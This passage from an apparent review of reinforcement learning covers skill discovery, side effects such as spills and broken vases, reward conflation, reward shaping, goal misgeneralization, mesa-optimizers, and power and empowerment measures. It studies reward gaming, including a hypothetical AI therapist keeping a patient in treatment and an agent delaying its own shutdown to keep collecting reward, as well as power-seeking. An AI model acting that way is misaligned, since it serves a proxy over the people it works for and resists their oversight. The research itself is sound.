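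The second fault concerns the starting position. METRA's robot always began training episodes from the same spot, and when the researchers moved it, the same code produced different paths. GenDa therefore withholds from the low-level policy the information that φ already captures, which is largely the robot's location. Each method's skills then faced goal-reaching tests in which a new high-level policy could choose among the skills but not change them. The success rates, averaged over four runs, were:

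| Robot and test | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Dog, random start | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

GenDa clearly performed best overall, although its quadruped still failed about two times in three from a random start. METRA's figures are more worrying for anyone relying on a skill's description, because a person who watched a METRA skill from the usual start and labelled it "walk north" might find that the label was wrong a few metres away. Campos and colleagues had seen a related problem with the older methods. When they moved the start from the centre of a corridor to its left end, training produced completely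 different skills.

GenDa keeps METRA's preference for large movements, which its designers say makes it harder to handle objects precisely. The kitchen method has a similar bias and may miss skills that involve moving slowly.

Some researchers prefer to have agents learn skills during the task. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent named Wayfarer learns its options while it plays, so its choices in the game affect which options it discovers.

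### Spills, breakages and resets

None of these rewards depends on whether people want the change. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. Several groups now add safety constraints or human preferences, as *COLLIE* (2026) describes, but the basic methods have neither.

The spill in the four rooms shows how the two families differ. Two equally recognisable skills get the same mutual-information reward even if one ends in the spill and the other stops beside it, but a distance reward can be higher for crossing the spill. Suppose φ measures progress south and the robot starts at the key with 12 steps. Going straight across the spill earns 12, while going round it takes two sideways steps and earns 10. In a two-dimensional test with hazardous areas, Hussonnois and colleagues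 found that LSD's skills covered more of the room than DIAYN's, while their own method, which learns from human preferences, avoided the hazards.

Breaking things can also increase the reward. Suppose two of the four skills end in the south-west room, which contains a vase, and the other two each end in a room of their own. The discriminator can't tell the first two apart, so it gives each a probability of 0.5, and each gets a reward of 1 bit. If one of them knocks over the vase, the discriminator can tell them apart, and both can get 2 bits.

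DIAYN's bonus for random action makes breaking the vase more attractive, because the vase stays broken and the robot can then wander anywhere while its skill can still be identified. The controllability-aware distance would also give breaking the vase a high reward at first, since the change is unusual for an agent that has never broken one. These conclusions come from the formulas rather than from experiments. In the closest experiment, the grid of pushable blocks, the agent rearranged objects because their positions made its outcomes easier to distinguish.

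Damage that the recorded state leaves out doesn't affect the reward. *Diversity is All You Need* explains why its discriminator looks at states and not actions by noting that an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move. A skill that almost crushes the cup would therefore look the same as a gentle one.

The effect of irreversible acts depends on whether training resets the environment. These methods normally train in episodes, and the simulator restores everything at the start of each one. The robot can break the vase and collect the extra reward in every episode, because the damage doesn't carry over to the next.

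A robot that trains continuously in a real building has only one vase. Once the vase is broken, it looks the same whichever skill is running, so the reward for each of the two skills drops back to 1 bit. The robot will learn to protect the vase only if its value estimates include reward from after the current skill ends, which they don't in episodic training.

METRA also has difficulty with one-way changes. Distance in φ is the same in both directions, so the shorter direction limits how far apart two states can be. If the robot can break the vase in one step but can never repair it, the intact and broken states can be at most one step apart in φ. A permanent change therefore counts for no more than a reversible one that takes equally long. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge that the method may be too restrictive in environments with many one-way changes, and suggest replacing φ's distance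 with an asymmetric one. This would let the agent represent that a change can't be undone, but the agent would still need another source of information about whether the change was harmful.

An agent can learn to avoid some irreversible outcomes without any penalty for them. Gregor and colleagues built a "dangerous" grid in which a wrong move sent the agent to a corner that it had little chance of leaving. The agent learned to check its position before each move and to cross the grid safely. It was rewarded for skills that could be told apart by where they ended, and trapped runs end in the same place whatever the skill. Such an agent has no reason to avoid damage that leaves its own choices open, and it has a reason to take irreversible actions that add to those choices, such as picking up the key.

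## When a means is pursued as an end

The key in the four rooms is useful only because it opens the store-room door, but an agent can come to pursue it for its own sake. This may happen because the designer split the task into parts, because the reward includes a bonus for reaching the key, or because the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and each cause needs a different remedy.

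### The nearest door

If a low-level policy learns only from reaching its subgoal, it pursues that subgoal as an end from the start. Dietterich gives an example in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. A robot starts in one room, has to reach a goal in the next, and loses 1 point for each move. The designer splits the trip into two subtasks, "exit the room" and "go to the goal". The goal is 2 moves from the room's upper exit and 6 moves from its lower one, but either exit completes the first subtask equally well. The robot therefore learns to take the nearer exit, even when that makes the whole trip longer.

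Suppose the robot stands 2 moves from the lower exit and 4 from the upper. The whole trip takes 8 moves through the lower exit and 6 through the upper. The exit skill takes the lower exit.

Dietterich uses two standards to describe this. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it collects the most reward of all the policies that fit the given division into subtasks. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The robot that takes the nearest exit meets only the recursive standard. Dietterich designed MAXQ to meet this weaker standard because a skill learned without regard to its context is easier to reuse, although ignoring context also makes the exit skill wrong for some journeys.

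The designer can fix the problem by adding a "pseudo-reward" at each exit, equal to the value of the rest of the trip: −2 at the upper exit and −6 at the lower. The upper route then scores −6 in total and the lower route −8. But these numbers are right for only one goal, and the designer has to guess them. Dean and Lin showed in 1995 that an algorithm can start from rough guesses and correct them, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly, which may take as long as learning without subtasks. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another option, giving the subtask the robot's destination as an input. The exit skill can then pick the right exit, but it has more to learn.

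A badly chosen stopping condition can cause worse problems than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer counts the second subtask as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most cells a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks out, the exit subtask sends it back in, and it loops forever. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make, even when a person writes each condition by hand.

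MAXQ subtasks do count any task reward or penalty that arrives while they run, so a penalty for the spill would reach the policy that walks across it, unlike in HIRO. But like a HIRO worker, that policy ignores what happens after its subtask ends. The high-level policy can sometimes make up for this by choosing a different subtask, if it learns from the right reward.

### A reward for getting halfway

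The high-level policy can't correct the problem if its own reward is wrong. Marklund and colleagues study one such error, which they call conflation: rewarding a state for what it leads to, as if it were good in itself. They define it as

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value of a state under the best policy, and r̂ is the proxy reward that the agent learns from. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't affect which policy is best. The number β, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the agent receives a state's value as if it were reward.

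Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The designer wants the highest average reward per step over the long run.

- In the common state, the reward is 0. "Move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. "Move" always leads to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then always returns to the common state.

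With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 in total. Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20, or 5, instead of −1.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going round the cycle | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

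An agent that maximises the proxy stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. It can collect the proxy reward of 5 there at every step, but can collect the 100 at the terminal goal only about once in 102 steps. Any proxy reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal would also keep the agent there. The proxy would still look reasonable to most people, since it rates the terminal goal twenty times as highly as the instrumental goal.

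The proxy in the table is very close to a mixture of 94% reward and 6% value. With these numbers, about 2% value is enough to make the agent stay put. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment, for any degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that is best under the proxy scores −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β². For β = 0.02, M would have to exceed 22,500, but the worked example fails at a much smaller M.

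### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

Designers often reward intermediate steps deliberately, to speed up learning. Means and ends can also be conflated unintentionally. In a common method of reward learning, a person compares pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method looks for a reward function that explains the choices. It assumes that people choose the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how promising a clip's final state is.

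Suppose two clips start with the robot in the same cell. In one it steps onto the key, and in the other it steps away from the key. Neither clip contains any reward, but most people would choose the first because the key leads to the parcel. The method therefore learns a reward for stepping onto the key. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and enough one-step comparisons like this to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

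In the three-state example, a proxy of this kind produces the worst policy for any ε below 1, as long as M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value, but the agent can still learn the worst policy.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in other environments that have two properties:

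- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have high value and are easy to visit often, but their reward is well below average.

The four rooms fit this description. The robot can collect the parcel only once, because doing so ends the episode, but it can stand on the key's cell for as long as it likes. If the designer adds a reward of 0.05 for every step it waits there, then with γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or 0.5. Fetching the parcel is worth 0.31, so the robot waits.

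Marklund and colleagues discuss a similar case from Ibarz and others (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games using learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high there because the rung leads towards the key.

Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that it is good for a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, which is an early step in real treatment. The therapist could then repeat that step forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. An agent given a small reward for each step towards shutting itself down might stay on to keep collecting the reward. Neither example shows how common the problem is. Marklund and colleagues proved their theorems about misaligned behaviour only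 for the three-state environment, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward functions.

### Bonuses that cancel out

There is a well-known way to reward progress without creating this incentive. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following bonus to the task reward for each move from s to s′:

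F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 0.5 when the robot stands on the key's cell with the key, and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses are:

| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Step onto the key's cell and pick up the key | 0.45 |
| Wait there for one step | −0.05 |
| Step off | −0.50 |

The robot gets a bonus for reaching the key, but now it loses 0.05 for each step it waits. If it waits forever, the losses add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or 0.5, the same amount it would lose by leaving at once. It also loses 0.5 if it waits for a while and then leaves. The bonus therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer any of these plans, so its choice depends only on the reward for the parcel.

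The same cancellation happens on any route. When the discounted bonuses are added up over T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this derivation to show that every policy's return changes by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment.

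One answer to conflation is to reward the increase in value from one state to the next, which doesn't trap an agent in a state the way rewarding the state's value can. If Φ is the true value function, the task reward plus this bonus equals, on average, the advantage of the chosen action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. If a system learns this sum from data, the method depends on how accurately it does so. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and others in which agents performed poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

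*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions on the guarantee. In tasks that end, designers normally set the potential to zero in every final state, because otherwise the robot would keep the bonus if an episode stopped while it stood on the key's cell. The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which an agent may not have found when training stops. In simple Q-learning with a table of values, the bonus has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ instead of zero, so it works as a hint about where to go, which later experience can correct.

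Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward. If the best policy under that reward crosses the spill, it is still the best policy after the designer adds the bonus.

### Why learned subgoal rewards rarely cancel

Most rewards that agents compute for their own skills don't have this form. With DIAYN, a robot can stand still in a state that identifies its skill, collect the reward at every step, and lose nothing when it leaves. Adding this reward to the task reward could therefore create the same incentive as the 0.05 reward for waiting on the key's cell.

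Eigenoptions and LSD come closer to potential-based reward shaping, because both reward a difference between two states. But their formulas leave out the discount factor, and they provide the skill's entire reward, so there is no earlier task reward whose best policy they could preserve. Bahrpeyma points out that the same is true of a reward function learned from people's choices if it replaces the task reward.

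Novelty bonuses shrink as the agent revisits a state, but no later penalty cancels the bonuses it has already received. An agent that discovers subgoals during training also has to change its potentials. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the bonuses still cancel if each one uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. But many agents learn from stored experience, and updating only one of the two potentials in a stored bonus breaks the cancellation.

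Researchers have tried several fixes. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the potential depend on the states the agent has already visited, so that it can reflect which subgoals the agent has reached. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that converts any reward into potential-based form and a 2022 result showing that the conversion can still change the best policy.

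The ADOPS method uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the exploration bonus at each step, so that the bonus can't make a worse action score higher than a better one. This guarantee depends on training settling on a stable policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier corrections did no better than exploring without one.

### Too many keys

An agent can pursue a means as an end even when its reward is correct and includes nothing for the means. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a maze game in which the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up one key.

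The standard set-up for the experiments was 100,000 randomly generated levels and 200 million steps. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The agent was then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was holding.

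Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. They describe the goal it learned as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". In training, this goal worked nearly as well as the intended one, and it may have been easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests. They infer this goal mainly from the agent's behaviour, and they acknowledge that other goals could explain what they observed.

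In another of their games, CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right. The network that estimates value rated positions beside the end wall most highly, whether or not there was a coin. But when they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour didn't match its value estimates.

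Training the agent on more varied levels reduces this failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels reduced it greatly. More variety was needed in the keys-and-chests game, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. With ordinary training, the failure persisted until about 10% of the training levels were like the test levels.

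They argue that if levels where the two goals require different behavior are rare enough, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses so little reward in training that its policy counts as almost optimal. To prevent this, they choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. A key-collecting agent has high regret in key-rich levels, so it trains on more of them. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will also be close to optimal on any mix of the available levels.

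The method depends on estimating regret well. When a program calculated the best possible return exactly, the strongest method avoided the failure even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was key-rich. When the method instead used the best return the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent rarely did well in key-rich levels by chance, so its regret there looked smaller than it was. The approach also assumes that the designer can generate levels that reveal the problem and that the reward is correct in them. If an agent invents its own subgoals, the designer may not know in advance which levels those are, although a regret-based method can find some that the designer didn't specify.

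### When is a skill an inner optimizer?

People who worry about misaligned subgoals sometimes describe each low-level policy as a small agent with its own aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. If training produces a network that does this, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer. Its objective is whatever training produced, which may differ from the reward the programmers chose.

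A mesa-optimizer has to search for ways to meet an objective, so serving a purpose isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that "mesa-optimizer" doesn't mean a subsystem or a subagent, so a policy doesn't qualify just because it is the lower level of a hierarchy.

Applied to skills, the definition separates three cases:

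| Low-level policy | Does it search while acting? | Inner optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
| A network that turns the current state and a target directly into a move | No | No. Training optimized it to reach targets |
| A planning program, written by the designer, that looks for routes to a target | Yes | An optimizer, but the designer built the search |
| A network that has learned to compare possible plans and pick the one that best meets an objective it represents | Yes | Yes |

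A typical HIRO worker could belong to the first row. It receives an explicit target, but the formula for distance to that target is part of the training method, and the trained network can act without calculating it. The worker could belong to the third row if it had learned to predict where different moves lead and to compare the results. The target would then be an input to its objective, which might still differ from the distance formula.

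Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments, including the one with the key-collecting agent, don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The agent's network could have learned to head for the nearest key without comparing any plans.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that an inner optimizer would pursue its objective more reliably in unfamiliar places than a network with only learned habits, because it works out its behaviour from that objective. An optimizer whose objective was to collect keys might find ways of getting them that it had never practised, while a network with just a key-fetching habit would be more likely to fail when the habit stopped working. Watching a network collect keys in a familiar maze wouldn't show which kind it was, since the definition depends on how the network chooses its moves.

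## Power, empowerment and variety of skills

An agent that aims to learn a variety of skills has a reason to pick up a key, because the key gives it one more place to go. Picking up the key also seems to increase the agent's power, which researchers measure in more than one way. POWER, written in capitals, is how well an agent could do at many different goals from a given state. Empowerment is how much the agent's actions could influence what happens next. Both describe a state that the agent might be in, whereas variety describes a set of skills.

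### POWER

On one prominent view in philosophy, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this into a formula by treating every possible reward function as a goal:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R assigns a reward to each state, V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front converts a discounted total into an average per step.

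Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent is far-sighted (γ is close to 1). Rewards on the way hardly matter then, so the agent heads for the best state in which it can stay for good. If only one such state is within reach, the average reward there is 1/2. If there are k, the agent takes the best of k random numbers. The best is below x only if all k are, which has probability xᵏ, so its average is

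1 − ∫₀¹ xᵏ dx = k/(k + 1)

Two lasting outcomes therefore give a POWER of 2/3, and three give 3/4.

These figures depend on the choice of reward functions. If the only function considered gives reward for staying in a locked cupboard, the cupboard has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues address this dependence by comparing states across many rearrangements of the rewards in their theorems about what optimal agents tend to do.

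The formula also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, the agent can reach five lasting outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action among an astronomical number of useless ones. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. Once it knows the way to three outcomes it scores 3/4, and if it knew the way to all five it would score 5/6. It gains power in this sense just by learning, without changing its position. A new skill can have the same effect if it takes the agent somewhere it couldn't reliably reach before.

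### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control that would work for any animal or robot, whatever its goals. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, in which players do better on average when they have more moves available. Counting moves isn't enough in general, because different actions can have the same result. They borrowed the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication. The agent's actions are the message, and its own sensors, n steps later, are the receiver:

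empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over those sequences. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses.

If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. The states from the POWER example then compare as follows:

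| Lasting outcomes within reach | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.64 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 7.64 |

The two measures rank these states in the same order, but going from 100 outcomes to 200 adds one bit of empowerment and almost no POWER. With uniform rewards, the best of 100 outcomes is already nearly as good as an outcome can be. Empowerment has no such ceiling because it doesn't depend on how useful the outcomes are. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash and see it. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful.

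### Does the key add power?

The answer for the robot depends on how far ahead it looks and on what counts as a different outcome. Leave out the parcel, and treat each room as a single place where the robot can stay. In the long run, a robot without the key can still go and get it, so all five places are open to it either way:

| What counts as an outcome | Without the key | Holding the key |
|---|---|---|
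| Location only | 5 outcomes (POWER 5/6, 2.32 bits) | 5 outcomes (POWER 5/6, 2.32 bits) |
| Location, and whether the robot has the key | 9 outcomes (POWER 9/10, 3.17 bits) | 5 outcomes (POWER 5/6, 2.32 bits) |

In the second row, picking up the key lowers both measures, because the robot can't put it down again and so loses the four outcomes in which it has no key. If it could put the key down, it could still reach all nine outcomes and the difference would disappear.

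A short horizon reverses the result. Suppose the robot is in the south-east room and looks only one room ahead. Without the key it has three options (stay, go north or go west), or 1.58 bits. With the key it can also enter the store room, which makes four options, or 2 bits. Resources such as keys add power mainly for an agent that has limited time or discounts the future heavily, since a patient agent can fetch them later unless someone else takes them.

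### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues compare POWER and empowerment in an appendix and find that empowerment gives odd results in some small environments. One problem is that the result can depend on the choice of n, the number of steps. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of three rooms in a row and has to change rooms at every step. After one step it can be in either side room, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but after two steps it is always back in the middle, so its empowerment is 0 bits. The value keeps alternating as n grows, whereas POWER converges to a single number as γ approaches 1.

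The other problem is that empowerment, in its original form, depends only on where the agent can end up. Suppose a robot walks down the left or right corridor and then enters the left or right room. In one building, each corridor leads only to the room on its own side, and in the other, both corridors lead to both rooms. In either building the robot can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is the same in both at every horizon. But if the robot gets one reward for taking the left corridor and another for entering the right room, it can collect both only in the second building. If the reward for each corridor and room is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the best total averages 1.23 in the first building and 1.33 in the second.

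Turner and colleagues accept that measuring influence over the whole path, instead of the last state, might fix this. The first building would then score 1 bit and the second 2 bits. They still prefer POWER for this kind of problem because it comes directly from the value function.

### Having skills and seeking strong positions

Many skill-learning methods maximise I(S;Z), which closely resembles empowerment because both are mutual information between something the agent chooses and where it ends up. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, explain the difference using two terms from earlier work. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a particular starting state. Potential empowerment is the highest mutual information that any set of skills could achieve from that state. It measures how much control the state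 offers, whether or not the agent has learned to use it.

Maximising potential empowerment leads to very different behaviour from maximising effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues use the example of a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that is rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. An agent that maximises effective empowerment from the peak learns a skill for each trail and walks down.

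Suppose a robot stands in a hall with four exits. Three lead to ordinary rooms and one leads to a cupboard whose door locks behind it. Four skills, one per exit, carry 2 bits of information, and the cupboard skill earns as much reward as each of the others because its ending is just as easy to recognise. If the robot is instead rewarded at each step with the potential empowerment of its current state, looking one room ahead, it gets 2 bits in the hall and 0 bits in the cupboard. This reward discourages it from entering the cupboard.

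A diverse repertoire therefore includes skills for reaching weak positions as well as strong ones. If a robot in the four rooms learns one skill for each of the nine outcomes in the table above, five of the skills take the key and four leave it alone. Variety gives the robot a reason to learn how to get the key, but not to hold it whenever possible.

Position still matters to a variety-seeking agent that starts in a cramped space, because it can tell more skills apart if some of them first take it out of that space. Once the agent has a broad repertoire, a high-level policy with a different goal can use the skills that lead to strong positions and ignore the rest. Learning varied skills therefore makes an agent more capable of gaining power without making it aim for power.

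The distinction matters because existing methods such as DIAYN maximise effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximises potential empowerment in large, continuous environments.

### Central states and doorways

Ji and colleagues' main theorem describes potential empowerment as a radius:

potential empowerment(s) = min over q of (max over p of D(p‖q))

Each p is a probability distribution over final states that the agent could bring about from s by following some policy. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far p is from a reference distribution q. The formula picks the q that minimises the distance to the furthest p, like the centre of the smallest circle that encloses a set of points. If the agent can reach any of three outcomes with certainty, q gives each a probability of 1/3, and each outcome is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, away. In the locked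 cupboard, only one p is possible, so the radius is zero.

The theorem also shows that the best skills all lie on the edge of the circle. A state with high potential empowerment is therefore one from which the agent can reach very different futures, and the skills that exploit this potential lead away from the centre. In an empty 5-by-5 grid, the middle cell had the highest potential empowerment.

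A second result links potential empowerment to the effort that an agent saves by committing to a skill. Imagine that the agent makes repeated attempts to end up in some state s′, starting from s each time, and that every skill stops at a random moment. Let T be the average number of attempts it needs if it draws a new skill for each attempt, and T_z the number if it repeats skill z every time. Then

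potential empowerment(s) = max E[log T − log T_z]

The average is over skills and the states they end in, and the maximum is over sets of skills. If four skills reliably lead to four different rooms, choosing skills at random takes four attempts on average to reach a given room, while using the right skill takes one. The difference is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1, or 2 bits, where each bit corresponds to halving the number of attempts.

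This suggests why doorways should score highly. A robot in a doorway that commits to "east" or "west" immediately determines which half of the building it will end up in. The equation holds for every state, although Ji and colleagues title the result "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states". Their evidence about doorways comes from calculations on 8-by-8 grids with a wall and a narrow opening. When skills lasted about one step on average (γ = 0.5), the highest scores were at the opening and in the middle of each half. When they lasted about 19 steps (γ = 0.95), the highest scores were at the opening. The pattern therefore depends on how long skills last, and a few small grids don't show that every bottleneck scores highly.

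Another experiment resembles the four rooms. An agent started at the bottom of a hallway, with a key at the top that gave it access to the rest of a 5-by-5 grid. Its only reward was the potential empowerment of each state it visited. It fetched the key and went to the middle of the grid. This is a clear case of an agent acquiring a resource that no task required. However, the agent could put the key back where it found it, and a program that knew the map had already estimated the reward for every state. The experiment doesn't show that a robot learning from a camera would do the same.

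### When more bits don't help

Empowerment's supporters have long hoped that it would prepare an agent for whatever task comes next. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of this for environments with finitely many states. In their setting, an agent with fixed skills learns of a new reward function, drawn at random with no preference between states, and picks its best skill. Its average return is at least about half the mutual information of its skills, measured in nats.

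A set of skills with more bits of empowerment can still be less useful. Ji and colleagues compare a state with two outcomes that the agent can reach with certainty to a state with three outcomes, each of which it reaches 77% of the time when it tries. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has about 0.57, yet the second scores higher on their measure of adaptation. This result depends on their decision to make rewards more variable when there are more outcomes. With equally variable rewards, the two states score almost the same, at 0.56 and 0.55.

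The other counterexamples don't depend on such details. In a continuous space, a thousand skills could end at a thousand distinguishable points within a centimetre of each other. They would carry almost 10 bits, but they would all be worth nearly the same for any reward that changes smoothly from place to place. If the rewards that matter vary only in ways the skills don't control, even unlimited bits can bring no benefit. POWER has the first weakness too if every point gets an independent reward, but a researcher can correct it by choosing reward functions that give neighbouring points similar rewards.

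### Whose empowerment?

A designer can also reward a robot for someone else's empowerment. If a visitor to the four rooms has no key, such a robot has a reason to bring her one, even though it doesn't know she wants the parcel.

The more usual approach is to infer a person's goal from her behaviour and then help with it. This goes wrong if the robot guesses badly or if her real goal isn't among the ones it considers. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoid the guess by giving the robot this reward:

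reward = original reward + c × the person's empowerment

The original reward covers duties such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the balance between that reward and empowerment. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses her goal opens door B by mistake. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

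They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and a helper could move the blocks. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps when she did:

| Helper | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
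| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

The goal-inferring helper failed when it put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence about the goal, and the two were stuck. The empowerment helper avoided this failure, but the person it helped took longer to reach the goal. Inference is the better method when the list of possible goals is short and correct. Du and colleagues also had people land a simulated spacecraft with help from a program that used the spread of the craft's possible final states as a rough substitute for empowerment. The program learned to steady the craft, and people landed it more often.

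Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment instead, which makes the method practical in larger environments such as the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Their robot maximises the mutual information between each of the person's actions and the states that follow, given how she currently behaves. It can estimate this however she behaves, so it needs to know which actions are hers but not what her goals are. They prove that maximising effective empowerment also maximises a lower bound on her average expected reward, if she tends to choose better actions, can reach every state, looks far enough ahead and is equally likely to have any of a very evenly spread range of goals.

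Real goals are rarely spread so evenly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example where they aren't. A person has one of four goals and three steps to act. The robot can either make her goals reachable, or block them and give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, she has eight choices at each step (one of the switches, or none), which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits over the three steps. With her goals reachable, there are only 13 possible histories (any of four goals reached at any of three times, or no goal reached), which gives log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximises her potential empowerment gives her the switches.

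Ruiz-Serra and colleagues raise this objection to both assistance methods. It seems weaker against the effective version, because switches she ignores do not increase her actual influence.

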